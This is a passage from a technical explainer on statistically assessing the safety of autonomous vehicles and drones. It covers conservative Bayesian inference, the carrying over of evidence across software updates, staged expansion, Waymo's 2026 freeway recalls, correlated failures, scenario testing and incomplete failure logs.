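This evidence does not settle whether Waymo's vehicles cause fewer deaths. If they also caused 82% fewer deaths, their rate would be about 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, and confirming that by the classical method would take 1.5 billion miles without a death. Assuming the same reduction for deaths as for injuries would make that driving unnecessary, but the assumption needs its own evidence, because a vehicle could be excellent at avoiding low-speed collisions and still make a rare mistake at high speed.

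Serious crashes are the closest available evidence. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, or about three where human drivers would have had 58. With 95% classical confidence, the reduction is at least 87%. The count could rise because Waymo leaves out cases whose police reports it has not yet obtained. Waymo's city figures place two of the three crashes in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, so two of them may be the fatal crashes already described. If human drivers would have been involved in about five fatal crashes over the same distance, roughly one in 11 of their 58 serious crashes would be fatal. Three crashes are too few to establish the proportion for Waymo, but they do not support assuming that it is the same.

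Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, answers that we do not know. He is right about deaths, but the evidence about injuries is now strong for the streets where Waymo operates.

### Why fewer take-overs do not show safety

Before a company removes the human driver, it usually tests with a safety driver who can take control. Each time control passes to that person, the company records a disengagement. California publishes these records, and the number of disengagements per mile has fallen over the years. Disengagements are far more common than crashes, but that does not necessarily make them firmer evidence than injuries.

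Disengagements are difficult to interpret because they depend on the safety driver as well as the vehicle. Some safety drivers take over because they are nervous or the ride is uncomfortable, when nothing dangerous is happening. In other cases, neither the vehicle nor the driver notices a danger, and luck prevents a crash, so no disengagement is recorded. Zhao and colleagues add that better software probably makes safety drivers worse at their job, because they pay less attention and are slower to believe that the vehicle needs help.

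Suppose a test fleet meets ten dangerous situations per 100,000 miles, and safety drivers take over in nine of them. Engineers then improve the software, which reduces the dangerous situations to six, but the drivers have become complacent and take over in only four. Disengagements have fallen by more than half, yet the number of dangerous situations in which the driver failed to take over has doubled from one to two. Safety drivers do become complacent. In January 2026, a May Mobility safety driver in Atlanta fell asleep with his hand resting on the steering wheel. The vehicle could not steer and hit a fire hydrant.

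A company judged on disengagements also has an incentive to reduce them without improving the vehicle, for example by telling its drivers to intervene less, which would make the testing more dangerous.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted software reliability growth models, which forecast failures from the pattern of past ones, to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data. They checked each model's earlier forecasts against what had happened and used the errors to correct later ones. The corrected forecasts can help a company plan its testing, but even with a perfect log they cannot show that the current software is safe, because a falling disengagement rate does not mean that every update is an improvement. If the latest update made the vehicle much worse, the forecast would not change until the next failures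 occurred.

Zhao and colleagues think such forecasts have one legitimate use in a safety argument, which is to provide the prior belief in CBI. The company would first have to remove the needless take-overs from its logs and add the dangers that its drivers missed. It would also have to show that the model is well calibrated at confidence levels such as 99%, which researchers have rarely tested.

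## Carrying a claim over to new software or a new place

The Waymo calculations treated the company's whole record as if it came from one unchanging vehicle in one place. Strictly speaking, a test record is evidence only about the version that produced it, in the conditions where it ran. A certificate is just as specific. If engineers retrain the drone's controller, they must prove the bound again for the new one, and if they start landing on a windy rooftop, the old plant model may no longer be adequate.

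Discarding the driving record after every change would make large claims impossible. At 17 million miles a month, Waymo needs 16 months to drive the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, and its software changes faster than that. Keeping the whole record assumes that no change did any harm. Zhao and colleagues extended CBI so that an assessor can state how likely that assumption is to be true.

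### A confidence that the change did no harm

Their model has two unknown failure rates, p₁ before the change and p₂ after it. The change can be a new software version or a move to another city. As in the single-version model, the assessor believes with probability θ that p₁ meets the engineering goal ε, and is certain that neither rate is below a floor p₀. The assessor now also believes, with probability φ, that p₂ is no greater than p₁. The aim is to find the lowest justified confidence that p₂ is at most p, after n₁ failure-free miles before the change and n₂ after it.

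Zhao and colleagues proved that the worst-case prior has three points, provided φ is greater than 1 − θ:

| Probability | Rate before the change | Rate after the change | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ + θ − 1 | ε | ε | Both versions only just meet the goal |
| 1 − θ | just above p | just above p | Both versions are slightly too dangerous |
| 1 − φ | p₀ | just above p | The old version was almost perfect and the change spoiled it |

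The assessor has two doubts, one about the old version and one about the change. The worst case keeps them apart, so that together they take up as much of the belief as possible. If φ is 1 − θ or less, they can take up all of it, and the worst-case confidence is zero. Otherwise, Bayes' rule gives:

confidence = G / (G + B + H)

G = (φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)ⁿ¹⁺ⁿ²

B = (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ¹⁺ⁿ²

H = (1 − φ)(1 − p₀)ⁿ¹(1 − p)ⁿ²

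Driving the old version makes B, the case in which both versions are too dangerous, less likely. It hardly affects the probability of H, the case in which the change introduced the danger, because an almost perfect old version would have produced a clean record anyway. Only miles driven after the change make H less likely.

In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that the old version is 100 times safer than human drivers, and wants 95% confidence that the new version is at least as safe as human drivers. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is just enough to support the same 95% confidence in the old version. The table shows how many fatality-free miles the new version then needs, and how many it would need if the old version had never been driven.

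| Confidence that the change did no harm (φ) | Miles needed with the old record | Miles needed without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 69 million |
| 0.99 | 19 million | 79 million |
| 0.8 | 177 million | 194 million |

Zhao and colleagues round the 177 million to "around 170 million". When φ is 1, the old miles count in full. A 1% doubt about the change adds 19 million miles to the driving required, and a 20% doubt makes the old record almost useless.

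The new version needs more than twice as much driving as the old one did, even though it is probably no worse. Zhao and colleagues explain that the old version started with a 90% belief that it met the goal. For the new version, the stated beliefs guarantee only 70%, because the 20% doubt about the change is subtracted from the 90%. They warn against discarding the old record just to get a better figure. A developer gains far more from verifying the new version's safety subsystem afresh, if that justifies a 90% belief about the new version directly, than from relying on its resemblance to the old one.

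### When a clean record weakens the claim

More driving on the old version reduces the driving required of the new version only up to a point. With φ at 0.8, the requirement falls to a minimum of about 161 million miles when the old version has driven 358 million miles without a death. After that, it rises by about one mile for every 99 further miles the old version drives without a death. With φ at 0.99, the new version needs no driving if the old version has driven between about 93 million and 14 billion miles without a death, but beyond 14 billion the requirement rises above zero.

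Zhao and colleagues call such a record "too good to be true". A vehicle that only just meets the goal kills someone about once in 9.2 billion miles. If the old version drove much further than that without a death, it was probably better than the goal. Under the worst-case prior, any old version better than the goal is one that the change made worse, so the clean record increases the belief that the new version is dangerous.

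Suppose the assessor of a drone fleet is 99% confident in the old controller's certified bound of 10⁻⁶ on collision probability and 99% confident that an update did no harm. Before any landings, the worst-case confidence that the updated drone's collision probability is below 10⁻⁵ is 98.0%. It peaks at 98.6% after about 220,000 safe landings with the old controller, then falls to 97.3% after a million and to 40% after five million. A thousand drones landing 50 times a day would reach five million in 100 days. For cars, a similar fall takes billions of miles.

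No sensible operator would trust an update less because its predecessor had an excellent record, so the result suggests that the assessor has stated too few beliefs. The result is partly reasonable, because the better the old controller was, the easier it is for an update to make it worse. But the stated beliefs also allow an update to turn a nearly perfect controller into a bad one, and they include nothing that favours both controllers being nearly perfect.

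Either of two further beliefs would prevent the collapse. If the assessor could rule out the update making the drone more than five times as dangerous, five million safe landings with the old controller would give more than 99.99% confidence in the new one. Ruling that out is a strong claim about a retrained neural network. Alternatively, engineers might prove for both controllers that no modelled gust causes a collision. If the assessor gives these proofs a 0.5 probability of holding in reality, the worst-case confidence stays above 98% however long the old controller's record becomes.

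Researchers have since extended the theory along similar lines. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites work by Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) that derives conservative confidence bounds from more general claims of improvement. Salako and Muhammad report that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues have added results for vehicles that change over time. Later research also combines evidence from operation before a change with prior confidence that the system has no faults, which makes the older record more useful when there is little data from after the change. All these methods still need evidence about the change itself.

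### Extending operation in stages

An operator with little evidence about a new version or place can limit its claim to saying that the next stretch of operation will probably pass without a mishap, then extend that stretch as its record of safe operation grows. Bishop and colleagues study this common practice of starting small and expanding, which they call "bootstrapping" confidence.

In the simplest version, the assessor states only a probability of perfection, P. Suppose the system has completed some amount of operation safely and the operator wants to run it for k times as much again. Let s be the chance that a faulty system would have completed the record so far. The probability of a mishap in the next stretch is then:

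(1 − P) s (1 − sᵏ) / [P + (1 − P)s]

The method uses the value of s that makes this largest. The result depends on the ratio k and not on the length of the record, so the same table serves for a hundred landings or a million miles. These are some of the values of P that Bishop and colleagues calculate:

| Future operation as a multiple of past operation (k) | P needed for 90% confidence of no mishap | P needed for 95% | P needed for 99% |
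|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

If the drone's assessor is 90% confident that a new rooftop holds no surprises that could cause a collision, 100 safe landings there justify 95% confidence that the next 300 will also be safe. If they are, the 400 safe landings justify the same confidence in another 1,200.

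Bishop and colleagues work through an example for vehicles in a controlled setting, such as self-driving trucks in a mine. The assessor is 92% confident that the trucks have no dangerous faults and requires 95% confidence of no mishap, so k is 5. Five trucks run safely for 24 months, and these 120 truck-months justify 600 more, which is ten years of operation for five trucks. But if the company then adds ten trucks a month, the growing fleet will use up the 600 truck-months in about ten months.

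The ten months are the time the company has before it needs fresh evidence. If it adds only three trucks a month for the first year and ten a month after that, this time never falls below 15.4 months. With steady growth it lengthens again, because the larger fleet also collects evidence faster. In the long run, if k is 5 and the fleet grows by the same number of trucks each month, the claim is justified for a future period about 1.45 times as long as the fleet's past operation.

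The 24-month pilot does not have the same support. There is no record before the first truck moves, so the worst-case chance of a mishap is the full 8% doubt, which exceeds the 5% the company accepts. Starting with five trucks limits how many can crash before anyone notices a fault, but a sufficiently bad fault would cause a mishap even in a small pilot.

The claim therefore depends entirely on the initial belief, and careful development can be poor evidence for that belief. Bishop and colleagues recall that early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

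For cars on public roads, nobody can plausibly claim a high probability of no faults. Bishop and colleagues instead suppose 80% confidence that the accident rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per kilometre, which is small enough to treat as zero during early tests. Requiring 90% confidence of no mishap gives a k of 3. A company could run one car for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. After those 13 car-months, it could keep the nine cars running for another 4.3 months. At 10,000 km per car each month, the rate can be treated as zero for about 100 car-months. A larger fleet will eventually have accidents even if it is acceptably safe, and in this model a single mishap removes all confidence. The model also assumes that neither the vehicle nor its surroundings change, so each update brings the operator back to φ.

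### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo expanded into a new environment, freeways, in stages. It began offering driverless freeway trips in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, at first only to some riders, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that its vehicles had already been driving on California highways for years. A year after the launch, Waymo offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

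In April 2026, six Waymo vehicles drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo wrote in its recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

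| Period in 2026 | Entries into closed freeway lanes | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Limits on freeway driving until Waymo improved how it handled closures |
| 18 May | 7 | New limits, a recall of 3,871 vehicles and a software update |
| 1 October to 9 November | 11 | A ban in California, a nationwide pause and a recall of 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The incidents in the last row happened after every driverless vehicle had the update. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, takes them from the later recall documents. On 9 November, three vehicles entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and drove briefly onto the shoulder.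 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. A spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* said that the incidents had recurred despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the 18 May incidents.

The city-street record was good evidence about hazards that the two environments share, such as a car braking ahead, but much weaker evidence about how the software would weigh a line of cones against fast traffic. When the software is uncertain on a city street, the vehicle can usually stop, but stopping on a freeway may cause a crash, as it did for one Waymo. The software handled a similar choice badly in the case behind another recall. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo that detected a flooded lane on a higher-speed road might slow down but not stop.

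If we treat all 271.3 million miles as city driving in which the vehicles caused no deaths, and keep the 90% belief that they are 100 times safer than human drivers there, the two-variable model gives a worst-case confidence that they match the human fatality rate on freeways. Before the first freeway mile, this confidence is 98% if φ is 0.99, 77% if φ is 0.8 and 43% if φ is 0.5. The city record can't help the assessor choose between these values, so evidence for φ had to come from freeway driving. Years of earlier freeway driving either included too few closures of this kind or did not lead to a lasting correction.

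The closed-lane entries also don't refute a claim about deaths. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them, so an assessor who counts only deaths or injuries would record no failures, even though road workers were in danger. Bishop and colleagues would prefer to count potential accidents as mishaps, and use actual accidents only where the logs contain nothing else. By that standard, Waymo would have had to halt its staged expansion after the first entry in April until it could justify a new starting belief.

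The entries also came in clusters. Five vehicles made the same mistake on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Vehicles with the same software that meet the same closure are likely to fail together, so the number of different closures is a better guide to the failure rate than the number of vehicles. Estimating that rate would also require the number of freeway closures that Waymo's vehicles handled correctly, which the July filing does not give.

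### What a fix does to the claim

The model's φ is the probability that a change did no harm, which is a weaker claim than that the change worked. The June update may well have made the vehicles safer, but the October and November entries show that it did not remove the fault. An assessor who dropped the April and May events from the record on the grounds that Waymo had fixed the problem would have been relying on the stronger claim.

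Waymo had a similar problem with school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that some of its vehicles had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. It had already updated the affected vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed, because most of the known violations came after it. A growing fleet meets more school buses, so the count alone does not show that the update made matters worse.

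The November recall for closed lanes still had no final remedy at the end of the month, and Waymo was keeping its vehicles off freeways in the meantime. The company filed a second recall on the same day, after a collision in which a vehicle was following a police officer's directions and the officer was briefly obstructed. Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November.

To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to show that its vehicles can handle construction zones and emergency scenes. Paoletto reports that the company plans to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car. The bootstrapping table suggests how strong a claim those tests could support. Suppose an assessor gives the next remedy a 52% chance of having removed the fault completely. After 1,000 closures handled correctly, Waymo could claim with 90% confidence that its vehicles would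 handle the next 500. If the earlier fixes had lowered that chance to 26%, the same record would support that claim for only the next 200. The tests would have to count as a failure every closure that a car would have entered if the specialist had not taken over.

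## When the test evidence rests on a doubtful model too

How much the drone's thousand safe landings reduced the doubt about its plant model depends on the formula (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives the chance that a drone with collision probability p lands safely n times in a row. This formula is also a model, and it assumes that the landings are independent and the collision probability is constant. Applying the result to ordinary deliveries also assumes that the test landings resembled them and that the log recorded every collision. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) uses the worst prior but takes these assumptions as given, so its answer can be optimistic if one of them is false.

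### When one failure makes the next more likely

Failures often cluster. A program whose internal state is corrupted may keep failing until someone restarts it, and an aircraft that flies into a storm may meet one difficult situation after another. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao continue work they began in 2023 on adding doubt about independence to CBI. They use a 1973 model by Klotz with two unknowns. One is p, the long-run probability that a run fails. The other is λ, the probability that a run fails if the previous run failed. When λ equals p the runs are independent, and when λ is larger the failures cluster. To keep the long-run rate at p, a run that follows a success must fail with probability (1 − λ)p/(1 − p). Hence:

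P(n safe runs) = (1 − p)[1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹

At λ = 0.9, failures come in bursts of ten on average. The bursts start about a tenth as often as independent failures would, so a clean record is about a tenth as informative. At λ = 1, every run repeats the result of the first, so the later runs provide no evidence.

The assessor states a probability that failures cluster. After a clean record, the worst-case prior puts all of that probability at λ = 1, with p just above the bound being claimed. Suppose the drone's assessor gives clustering a probability of only 0.1%. The worst-case confidence that the collision probability is below 10⁻⁵ then becomes:

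| Safe landings | Landings certainly independent | 0.1% doubt about independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.01% | 99.01% |
| 257,000 | 99.90% | 99.78% |
| 439,000 | 99.98% | 99.83% |
| 5 million | above 99.99% | 87% |
| 10 million | above 99.99% | 4% |

With the doubt, confidence peaks at 99.83%, short of 99.9%. It then falls because a drone that only just meets its certified bound of 10⁻⁶ would probably have collided at least once in five million landings, while the perfectly clustered drone would almost certainly have a clean record of any length.

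Salako and Zhao found the same rise and fall for a protection system that must meet a pfd of 10⁻⁴, with an assessor who starts 75% confident that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁵. In another of their examples, with 100,000 failure-free tests, a 0.35% doubt about independence raises the pfd that the assessor can claim with 99% confidence from 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.1. The jump is so large because testing cannot reduce this doubt. Once the doubt exceeds about 1% of the favourable belief that remains, the assessor cannot have 99% confidence in any small pfd.

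Belief in perfection prevents the collapse, since a perfect system always produces a clean record. In Salako and Zhao's nuclear example, the assessor is 70% confident that a simple reactor protection system has no faults. As clean tests accumulate, confidence in 10⁻⁴ rises towards a ceiling of roughly α/(α + c), where α is the belief in perfection and c is the doubt about independence. With c at 1%, the ceiling is 98.6%. If c is 30% or more, confidence stays at 70% however long testing continues, because all the doubt about the system could then lie at λ = 1.

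The drone's assessor needs an initial belief in perfection of about 10%. With less than that, enough good flight results will lower the assessor's confidence below its starting value of 99%.

A record with a few failures can eventually support more confidence than a clean one. Perfect clustering (λ = 1) would make a failure repeat forever, so a success after a failure rules it out. In Salako and Zhao's example, a vehicle must be shown to have a fatality rate below 10⁻⁸ per mile. Confidence eventually collapses if there are no deaths, but approaches certainty if some deaths are followed by enough safe driving. Each extra death greatly increases the driving required, and deaths on consecutive miles increase it even more. However, if the assessor's initial belief in clustering is at least as strong as their belief that the vehicle meets its goal, isolated deaths permanently reduce the worst-case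 confidence to zero.

A crash is still undesirable, and the useful information is that the system recovered from it. Engineers can look for evidence of recovery in other ways, for example by corrupting the controller's state on a test rig and checking whether a restart clears it.

The collapse also concerns the long-run average rather than the next run. In Klotz's model, a drone whose outcomes are perfectly clustered will never collide once it has landed safely. The worst-case probability of a collision on the landing right after 1,000 safe ones is therefore still about 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. A more important limitation is that each run in the model depends only on the previous one and λ stays the same throughout, whereas a real drone may land safely all summer and meet its first dangerous winds in autumn.

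### Different conditions, different failure rates

Even if the runs are independent, they need not share one failure rate. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, divides driving into conditions such as motorway or city and dry or snowy. Each condition has its own accident rate, and the overall rate is the average of these, weighted by how much driving takes place in each:

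overall rate = Σ (share of miles in condition i) × (accident rate in condition i)

The assessor has a prior for the shares as well as for the rates. Every mile updates the shares, but a mile in snow updates only the accident rate in snow.

In Popov's invented example, the worst of five conditions has an expected rate of 6.6 accidents per 1,000 miles and makes up an expected 10% of driving. Five vehicles then drive 500 miles without an accident, 127 of them in that condition. Its expected rate falls to 4.7, but its expected share of driving rises to 23%. As a result, the expected overall rate rises from about 2.30 to 2.45 accidents per 1,000 miles. For comparison, Popov applied a model with a single accident rate to the same prior and the same miles:

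| Claim: accidents per 1,000 miles at most | Confidence before driving | After, with one rate | After, with five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 41.2% | 56.0% | 36.1% |
| 3 | 82.1% | 91.2% | 76.3% |

The pessimism comes entirely from the changed mix of conditions. If the assessor kept the original shares and updated only the rates, the expected overall rate would fall to about 1.95. Whether the assessor should also update the shares depends on why the vehicles drove so much in the worst condition. If customers wanted to go there, future driving will probably be similar. If engineers chose that condition for testing, the miles are good evidence about its rate but not about its share of future driving.

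Popov correctly concludes that CBI can be optimistic, but two of his CBI figures are wrong. For the claim of at most three accidents, he reports a CBI confidence of 92.6%, which is higher than the 91.2% from the full prior. CBI takes the worst case over a set of priors that includes the full prior, so its confidence cannot be higher. He made the error by placing the 82.1% belief at a rate of one accident per 1,000 miles, when the belief is only that the rate is at most three. With the belief placed at three, CBI gives 82.1%, which is still above the 76.3% from the five-condition model.

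Salako and Muhammad reply in their 2026 paper that CBI would have been conservative if it had used the model with several conditions.

Popov's model also makes the strong assumption that the rates in different conditions are independent. A fault in recognising pedestrians could cause accidents in both rain and sunshine, so an accident in one should raise the estimate for the other. At the opposite extreme, the single-rate model treats a mile in any condition as equally good evidence about all of them. Popov suggests modelling partial dependence, but has no established way to elicit its strength.

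Separating the shares from the rates is still useful, because vehicles in one fleet can face very different risks. In *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025), the vehicles pool their data on the accident rate in each condition, and each then applies these rates to its own mix of driving. In the same invented fleet, one vehicle drove 45 of its 100 miles in the worst condition and another drove only seven there. Their expected rates are about 2.6 and 1.9 accidents per 1,000 miles, a difference that the fleet average hides. Popov looked for real accident data to test the method, but the databases he examined in the United States, Britain and Germany lacked the necessary detail.

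### What scenario tests can and cannot replace

A test record also has to match the operational profile, the frequency of each situation in real use. If strong gusts occurred a tenth as often in the drone's test landings as they will in service, 1,000 safe landings provide only as much evidence about gusts as 100 ordinary ones. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicle hazards that arise without any component breaking down, has a stopping rule for failure-free test driving:

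distance = −ln(α) / (acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour)

Here α is the accepted chance of passing a vehicle whose true rate is at the limit. With α at 5% and the human fatality rate as the limit, the rule gives 275 million miles, the same figure as in the RAND study. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* stresses that the distance counts only if the test routes sufficiently cover the relevant hazardous scenarios, including ones nobody has identified.

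Many companies try to avoid driving such distances by testing selected dangerous scenarios, mostly in simulation. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that this practice has no sound rule for when to stop testing and no way to estimate the remaining risk. Engineers often stop when their tests have covered a list of situations, but this coverage does not translate into a probability of a crash.

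Zhao and colleagues propose measuring the probability of failure per scenario, with scenarios drawn as often as they occur in real driving. Tests chosen for their difficulty can help estimate this probability if the assessor knows how often each kind of scenario occurs. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in one scenario in 10,000. About 3,000 failure-free tests of this situation would show with 95% classical confidence that the vehicle fails in at most one in 1,000 such encounters. The situation then adds at most 10⁻⁷ to the overall failure probability. Random driving would need about 30 million scenarios to include 3,000 such encounters.

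The saving is large, but it depends on the one-in-10,000 figure and on the pedestrians in the tests behaving like real ones. The other 9,999 scenarios also need their own evidence.

Difficult tests are not always better at finding faults either. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Difficult tests that find many such faults may improve safety less than ordinary driving that finds one common fault. Zhao and colleagues use simple models to show that neither approach is better in every case.

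A simulator adds the doubt that a scenario might end differently on a real road. Zhao and colleagues note that researchers still lack rigorous ways to turn a simulator's fidelity into a measure of risk, and they offer a first definition based on how closely simulated and real test results agree. A simple inequality shows why fidelity matters:

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(real failure where the simulator shows success)

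More simulation reduces only the first term. To bound the second, engineers have to run the same scenarios in reality. If 3,000 paired runs showed no such disagreement, the second term could still be as high as 10⁻³ at 95% confidence. Even a billion safe simulated runs could not by themselves support a claim much below that.

Popov similarly objects to safety arguments that generate many synthetic scenarios from a few real ones. Without a statistical interpretation, nobody can convert the results into an expected number of deaths.

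### What the log leaves out

All these calculations need an oracle that counts failures correctly. If the drone's log fails to record half of all collisions at random, the operator needs twice as many apparently clean landings to support the same claim. If it always misses one kind, such as a rotor clipping a cable without triggering the impact sensor, clean landings provide no evidence about that kind, however many there are. Salako and Zhao list a faulty oracle and tests that are easier than real operation among the pessimistic explanations for a long clean record.

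For a safety monitor, deciding what counts as a failure can be difficult. If a monitor makes a car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. In their 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts use data from before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. That reconstruction relies on another model, and the paper's calculations assume that this model's results are correct.

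They imagine a log of 50,000 decisions by such a monitor, all made by one software version on dry city streets in daytime, at junctions with traffic lights. The monitor raised two false alarms, missed two dangers and was right 49,996 times. A less detailed log might record only that the monitor failed four times.

To see what the missing detail is worth, suppose an assessor wants to claim a total failure probability of at most 5 in 10,000. Before seeing the log, the assessor is 90% confident that it is at most 1 in 10,000, and certain that it is at least 2 in a million. Salako and Muhammad's theorems give the following worst-case confidence in the claim:

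| What the log shows | Floor on the total only | Floor of 1 in a million for each type |
|---|---|---|
| Four failures, types not recorded | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Two false alarms and two missed dangers | 0% | 99.3% |
| Four failures of the same type | 0% | 6.6% |

The zeros arise because a floor on the total alone still allows a good monitor that never makes one of the two kinds of mistake. An assessor with the less detailed log would have reported 99.3% and thought it conservative, because it is the worst case over every admissible prior.

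The calculation is flawed because it finds the worst prior but not the worst record. For any one prior, the confidence after "four failures" is a weighted average of the confidences after each possible split between false alarms and missed dangers. At least one split therefore justifies no more confidence than that average, and often much less. Salako and Muhammad correct this by calculating the worst case for every split and reporting the lowest result. With separate floors, that result is 6.6% unless someone can establish that the failures were evenly divided. In this example, the detailed log would raise the confidence that the assessor can justify from 6.6% to 99.3%.

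The difference can be large after a single failure. In an example with far stricter targets, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. Restoring the earlier confidence takes about 10 billion further correct decisions if the assessor ignores the type of failure, but about 10 trillion if the assessor takes the type into account and has a floor for each type.

### A thousand landings in four days of wind

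The claim of 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ for the drone after 1,000 safe landings assumed that each landing gave an independent sample of the wind. At one landing every five minutes, day and night, 1,000 landings take about three and a half days. If the wind stays much the same throughout each day, the landings give about four independent samples.

How much this weakens the claim depends on how often a bad wind causes a collision. If it does so on only one landing in 10,000, a day of landings would probably not reveal the bad wind, and each landing still adds almost as much evidence as an independent one. If it does so on most landings, the first few landings of the day show whether that day's wind is bad, and the rest add almost no evidence.

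In the worst case, a bad wind makes every landing fail. The 1,000 successful landings then count as only four successful trials. For a landing later on the same day, the operator can be more confident than before, because the drone has already landed safely in that day's wind. For a landing on another day, the worst-case collision probability is about 8 × 10⁻⁴, about 170 times the earlier claim. Confidence in a bound of 10⁻⁵ hardly changes, because the 1,000 landings had raised it only from 99% to 99.01%.

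Separate evidence from real trials in strong winds would recover most of the loss if it showed that the drone collides on at most one landing in 100 even in a bad wind. The claim for another day would then be about 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, roughly twice the original figure. Without such evidence, the operator has to sample more winds. One landing a day for 1,000 days would restore the original claim if each day's wind were independent of the last, but weather persists and seasons differ, so that record would count for somewhat less than 1,000 independent trials.
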